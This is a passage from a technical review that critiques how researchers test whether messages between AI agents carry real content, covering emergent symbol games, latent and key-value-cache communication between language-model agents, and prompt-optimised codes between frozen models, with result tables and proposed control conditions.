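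The experiment also differs from the argument it is supposed to test. Zhang trained separate agents for each condition, so those given the fixed rule used it from the start and had no protocol of their own to translate from. Both groups sent four discrete symbols, so the experiment compares learned and imposed uses of symbols and doesn't compare symbols with anything else.

Even a well-controlled loss of efficiency would not support the conclusion, because how well a code works depends on how it fits the task, whatever format its users think in. Two people carrying a sofa round a corner may do better with grunts and nods than with compass bearings, but that doesn't mean they cannot think in sentences. A useful control would be a pair of agents whose decisions come from an explicitly symbolic program. If they also lost efficiency with a badly chosen code, we could not infer from the loss how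 the other agents think.

Zhang's evidence that the agents shared a convention is also weak, because it shows only that they used the four symbols with similar frequencies. A and B in the example use X and Y equally often, so they would pass this test even though each would misread every one of its own messages.

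## Applying the tests to messages between language models

Agents built on large language models already share a language, so they can write to each other. Some researchers now have them exchange vectors from inside the models instead, partly to save computation and partly because text leaves out most of what the sender computed. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the capacity of a token (a word or piece of a word) at about 15 bits and that of the corresponding vector at about 40,000. Capacity is an upper limit, and a receiver may use very little of it.

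### What the models pass to each other

For each token it reads or writes, a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, at every layer. The last hidden state, from the final layer, determines the probabilities for the next token. The model also stores a key vector and a value vector for each token at each layer. These make up the key-value cache, which lets the model use earlier tokens when processing later ones without recomputing them. An agent can send another agent its hidden states or its cache instead of the tokens it chose.

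*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method that pauses the receiver at a middle layer, combines its activation with one of the sender's, and lets the receiver continue. The method adds no weights to train, and it improved on text messages by up to 27% with less than a quarter of the computation. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents LatentMAS, which places one agent's whole cache in front of the next agent's own. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, notes that LatentMAS needs no training but has to transfer a very large amount of data between agents. The LatentMAS paper includes a theorem that the receiver's output is the same as if it had taken the sender's output as direct input. The theorem rules out loss in transit, but it doesn't show that the receiver needs or uses the message.

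This differs from a protocol learned from scratch, whose symbols are arbitrary. In LatentMAS the agents are copies of one trained model, so the receiver can read the sender's cache as if it were its own. The vectors get their meaning from earlier training on human text, and an arbitrary relabelling of them would not work. The cache is therefore more like shared memory than a convention. When the models differ or the message has to be short, researchers often add an adapter, a small network that converts the sender's vectors into ones the receiver can use. They typically train it on examples with known answers, which is closer to teaching the receiver to read the messages than to letting two agents develop their own code.

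### Separating content from presence

Extra vectors in a model's input can change its behaviour whatever they contain. They may confuse it, or nudge it into giving answers in the expected format. A tester can separate such effects from the effect of the content by changing only the message:

1. Record how often the receiver succeeds with the right message.
2. Remove the message.
3. Substitute a mismatched message.
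4. Substitute matched noise, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real messages.
5. Change one fact that the sender sees and deliver the message that results. If the receiver uses the fact, it should switch to the answer that the new fact supports, and not merely go wrong.

The first three conditions split the overall effect in two:

right − none = (mismatched − none) + (right − mismatched)

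The first bracket measures the effect that any message of this kind has on the receiver, and the second measures the effect added by the message's content. Unlike CIC, both include only changes in success.

Zhang and Emu (2026) applied this to LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, using two sizes of Qwen3, with about 4 and 8 billion weights. The table gives the effects in percentage points on school arithmetic (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH-500).

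| Test and model | Right − none | Mismatched − none | Right − mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the top row, the messages have no net effect because the harm from their presence cancels the benefit of their content. In the bottom row, the messages help a good deal, but a message about a different problem gives four fifths of the same benefit. These figures are rough because each row is based on only 40 to 100 problems. The 10-point gain in the bottom row, for example, is four problems out of 40.

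Zhang and Emu also had the receiver compose a message to itself with the same amount of computation. On MATH-500, the larger model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own. They treat this difference as the value of having a separate agent. But their figures also imply that the model scored about 8 points higher with the sender's messages about the *wrong* problem than with its own messages about the right one. The sender's knowledge of the problem can't explain that gap. Either the sender's messages help in some general way, or 40 problems are too few to measure the difference reliably.

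### A receiver trained to tell messages apart

Du and colleagues' system, Interlat, sends the last hidden states that the sender computes while it writes a plan. The receiver, a separately trained model with an adapter, then acts in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. The table gives success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the benchmark's "seen" and "unseen" tasks.

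| Message | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 0.5B, seen | 0.5B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70.5% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| From another task | 61.4% | 61.9% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| Noise with the same mean and covariance | 65.7% | 64.9% | 44.5% | 34.3% |
| White noise | 61.9% | 61.2% | 57.4% | 57.2% |

On seen tasks, the larger model scored 9 points higher with the right message than with a message from another task, a difference of nearly three standard errors assuming the episodes are independent. On unseen tasks, it scored only half a point higher with the right message than with matched noise, which is two episodes out of 402 (three runs of ALFWorld's 134 unseen test tasks). The smaller model did almost as well on unseen tasks with white noise as with the right message. Du and colleagues write that matched noise lowers performance more than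 another task's message does, but for the larger model it lowered performance less. The evidence that Interlat's receiver uses the content of its messages is therefore fairly good for seen tasks and weak for unseen ones.

The way Du and colleagues trained the receiver also affects what a mismatched message can show. One term in the loss rewarded the receiver for making different predictions when given the right message than when given another task's message. The receiver also reads a description of the task, so it could satisfy this term by checking whether the message fits the description and behaving normally only if it does. A mismatched message would then cause a sharp drop in success, even though the right message had given the receiver no new information.

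The comparison with no message guards against this. Interlat's receiver did about as well with another task's message as with none, so mismatched messages don't seem to have hurt its performance, and it did better with the right message than with either. However, this receiver had been trained with messages before they were removed. A receiver that Du and colleagues trained without any plan reached 65.7% on seen tasks and 62.7% on unseen ones. Compared with that receiver, the benefit of the messages falls to about 5 points on seen tasks and 3 points on unseen ones.

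Without the separation term, success on seen tasks fell to 58.8%. Du and colleagues conclude that the receiver then learns to ignore the message and rely on the task description. If so, the designers had to train the receiver to use the message because the task alone did not teach it to. Mismatched messages would test this explanation directly, since they should make no difference to a receiver that ignores them.

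### Hidden messages and substituted facts

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used diffusion language models in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and fills it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so two such agents can exchange messages while both answers are unfinished. Each message consisted of four vectors of 128 numbers. The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained an adapter for each task.

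| Task | No message | Right message | Mismatched message | One late message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | – |
| Code table | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Science questions (QASC) | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 87.8% |

In the chain task, the answer depends on two to four lookup facts divided between the agents. The test examples come in pairs that give the receiver identical information but differ in one of the sender's facts and in the right answer. A receiver that ignored the message would give the same answer to both and could be right at most half the time. When the researchers substituted a fact, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and chose the substituted fact in 72.9%. The 72.9% equals the ordinary success rate, probably because substituting the fact in one example of a pair recreates the other. If so, it is not independent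 evidence, but the pairing already makes the ordinary success rate strong evidence that the receiver follows the message.

The training here also rewarded the adapter for telling correct messages from mismatched ones. This weakens the test less than it does in Interlat, because both messages in a pair fit what the receiver knows equally well. The receiver has to use the fact that differs between them, and cannot pass by spotting a message that looks out of place.

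In the code-table task, one agent knows which of ten codes it needs and the other has the table of codes, so the first has to ask and the second has to reply. A single message just before the decision comes too late for this exchange, and the agents do no better than guessing.

The QASC questions have eight possible answers and depend on two scientific facts. Each agent saw the question, the options and one of the facts, along with four irrelevant statements. The right message raised the receiver's success by 8.2 points over silence, and a mismatched one lowered it by 25.8. The researchers trained the sender's side of this adapter to preserve the label of the correct answer, and did not explicitly train the adapter on right and mismatched pairs. They then chose mismatched messages from questions with a different label. The receiver might therefore be getting something like "the answer is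 C" rather than a scientific fact. A mismatched message would then be wrong advice, which would explain why it did more harm than silence.

The gain from the right message fits this reading too. The sender could presumably answer many of the questions from its own fact, and two partly independent guesses are better than one. On this reading, a single late message may have worked better than four exchanges because the sender had time to reach its own answer first. A tester could distinguish the two readings by giving the receiver a message from another question whose answer has the *same* label. This message should work as well as the right one if messages carry labels, and should be useless if they carry facts.

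Gazzaev and colleagues describe the channels as supervised and task-specific, and do not claim to have found an emergent language. An adapter trained on one task brought no detectable benefit on others.

### When the receiver can manage alone

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested released systems without retraining them, so training for the test could not explain any sensitivity to mismatched messages. They ran LatentMAS on benchmarks where the receiver sees the whole question and could answer without help, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Each test used 500 questions and five runs.

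| Model and test | Right cache | Mismatched cache | Cache of zeros | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 88.3% | 88.1% | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| 8B, GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 8B, MedQA | 75.2% | 74.8% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

It hardly mattered which question the cache came from. A non-significant difference could mean that a test was too small, so Cheng and colleagues checked whether the data ruled out any difference larger than 2.8 points, the average gain over text messages that LatentMAS's designers had reported. The data ruled out such a difference in all seven tests with Qwen3 models, which also included a 14B version. In one test, the right cache had a small advantage of 1.5 points, for the 4B model on GSM8K. Zhang and Emu had estimated 5.2 points for the same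 model and benchmark from far fewer problems. With Mistral-Nemo, a model from another company, the right cache showed no advantage, but the results varied too much to rule out a difference of 2.8 points.

On MedQA, a tester who compared the right cache only with zeros would have credited the message with 14.7 points. The message's content accounts for at most 0.4 of them. Another 3.7 come from damage done by the zeros, since the receiver did better with no cache. The remaining 10.6 come from having any real cache, and much of that benefit may be due to the format of the answers. Without a cache, the scoring program could not read 554 of 2,500 answers, compared with 34 with the right cache. Among readable answers, the receiver was right more often without a cache (82%) than with the right one (76%), though the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions.

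Matched noise was not a useful control here. It reduced success to less than 2% in nearly every case, because random vectors throughout the cache stop the model from producing sensible text. A low score with noise may therefore simply mean that the noise broke the receiver. A high score is more informative because it shows that the receiver can do well without the message's content, as Interlat's larger receiver did.

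Messages have little room to improve results on arithmetic and ARC-Challenge, because the receiver alone already succeeds more than 92% of the time. LatentMAS's larger reported gains were on tests with too few questions for this audit, including a programming test. The MedQA result is harder to explain by a lack of room for improvement.

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* offers a possible reason for the lack of an effect. In a four-agent system that passed hidden states, simple probes could identify the task type and the sending agent's role almost perfectly. A mismatched message from the same benchmark and agent would convey both just as well.

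### When the receiver needs the message

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the LatentMAS channel can carry any specific content by giving the sender facts that the receiver could not know. The sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. They tried the same task on C2C, which uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for a different model, and on KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In all three systems, the receiver succeeded almost every time when it had the list as text.

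| System | Right message | Mismatched message | Message from a list without the answer | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% |

With LatentMAS, the receiver did worse than guessing when given a mismatched cache from another example, because it followed that cache. About 64% of its answers were the ones that the other example's list supported, compared with 21% to 23% when the cache came from a list without the answer. When the receiver also had the correct list in its own prompt, a mismatched cache did no harm in any of 1,500 trials. The receiver can evidently read the cache, but the cache's content makes a difference only if the receiver lacks the information.

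KVComm passed on a little of the content, but the test could not detect that C2C passed on any. If the right message had been compared only with zeros, C2C would have appeared to help by 17 points. The result does not refute the published gains for C2C, which come mostly from tests with a much smaller receiver. The made-up words might also have been unlike anything C2C's converter had trained on, though C2C did no better when Cheng and colleagues put the facts into ordinary sentences.

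Even LatentMAS's perfect score may not show that the sender's "latent thoughts" carried the answer. The cache also contains the sender's prompt in processed form, so the receiver may have looked up the list there. When the researchers passed on only the vectors that the sender generated while thinking, success fell to about 3.5%, whether the receiver got the right cache or a mismatched one. This fits the lookup explanation but does not confirm it, because only about 19% of the answers were readable.

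### Codes that frozen models develop through prompts

Language models can also play a referential game with symbols that have no agreed meaning. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which one model was both sender and receiver, so shared weights may have helped the two roles agree. Anand and colleagues instead paired GLM-5 as sender with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as receiver, and changed neither model's weights.

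Each object was a string of four letters, each with eight possible values. The sender described the object in 12 symbols from an alphabet of two, and the receiver chose among eight candidates. Both agents then learned only whether the choice was right. Each could see its last 19 rounds. Occasionally a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, read one agent's scored rounds and proposed a new prompt for it, and an optimiser kept the prompts that scored better. The optimiser worked on each agent separately.

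Anand and colleagues compared the results with a stricter baseline than chance. If an object repeats a letter, a regular code repeats a group of symbols, so a receiver can rule out candidates with a different pattern of repeats without knowing what any symbol means. This strategy would succeed 58.9% of the time. With the optimised prompts, the pair succeeded 90.6% of the time on objects it had not seen before, even without its record of past rounds. With the original prompts, it succeeded 33.3% of the time under the same conditions. Almost all of the code therefore had to be in the optimised prompts, where anyone can read it. The code gave each letter its own block of three symbols.

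In a harder game, objects had three letters with six possible values each, and messages had eight symbols. Encoding each letter in a separate block would take nine symbols, but the agents could succeed by treating the object as a number in base 6 and writing it in binary. For instance, if k, b and q stand for 3, 5 and 4, the object "kbq" is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110. The success rate in the original set-up was only 11.2%, against a baseline of 5.6%. The receiver could apply the rule but had not discovered it, since its success rose from 6.0% to 96.8% when the researchers gave it the sender's rule.

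Anand and colleagues then penalised senders for using one message for two objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory for longer, and optimised the sender first. When Opus 4.8 rewrote the receiver's prompt, one run in ten led to the full code, with 87.8% success on new objects. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompt instead, all four runs led to the full code.

These results don't show how much of the code came from the agents' interaction. The same third model rewrote both agents' prompts, and in the easier game it gave both the same scheme, which numbered the letters in their listed order and wrote the numbers in binary. A model might well choose that scheme twice without any communication. Interaction seems to have contributed something, because success reached only 45.1% when the agents had no record of past rounds during optimisation, and the receiver's prompt then included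 an instruction not to assume a code. A tester could use different models to rewrite the two prompts, or pair a sender from one run with a receiver from another run that uses the same alphabets. If agents from different runs succeeded at once, the code would come more from the tendencies of the model that wrote the prompts than from a convention between the agents.

An agent may also fail to follow a readable prompt. In the harder game, one sender's prompt stated the base-6 rule in full, but the sender's messages fitted such a rule for only 75% of the objects.
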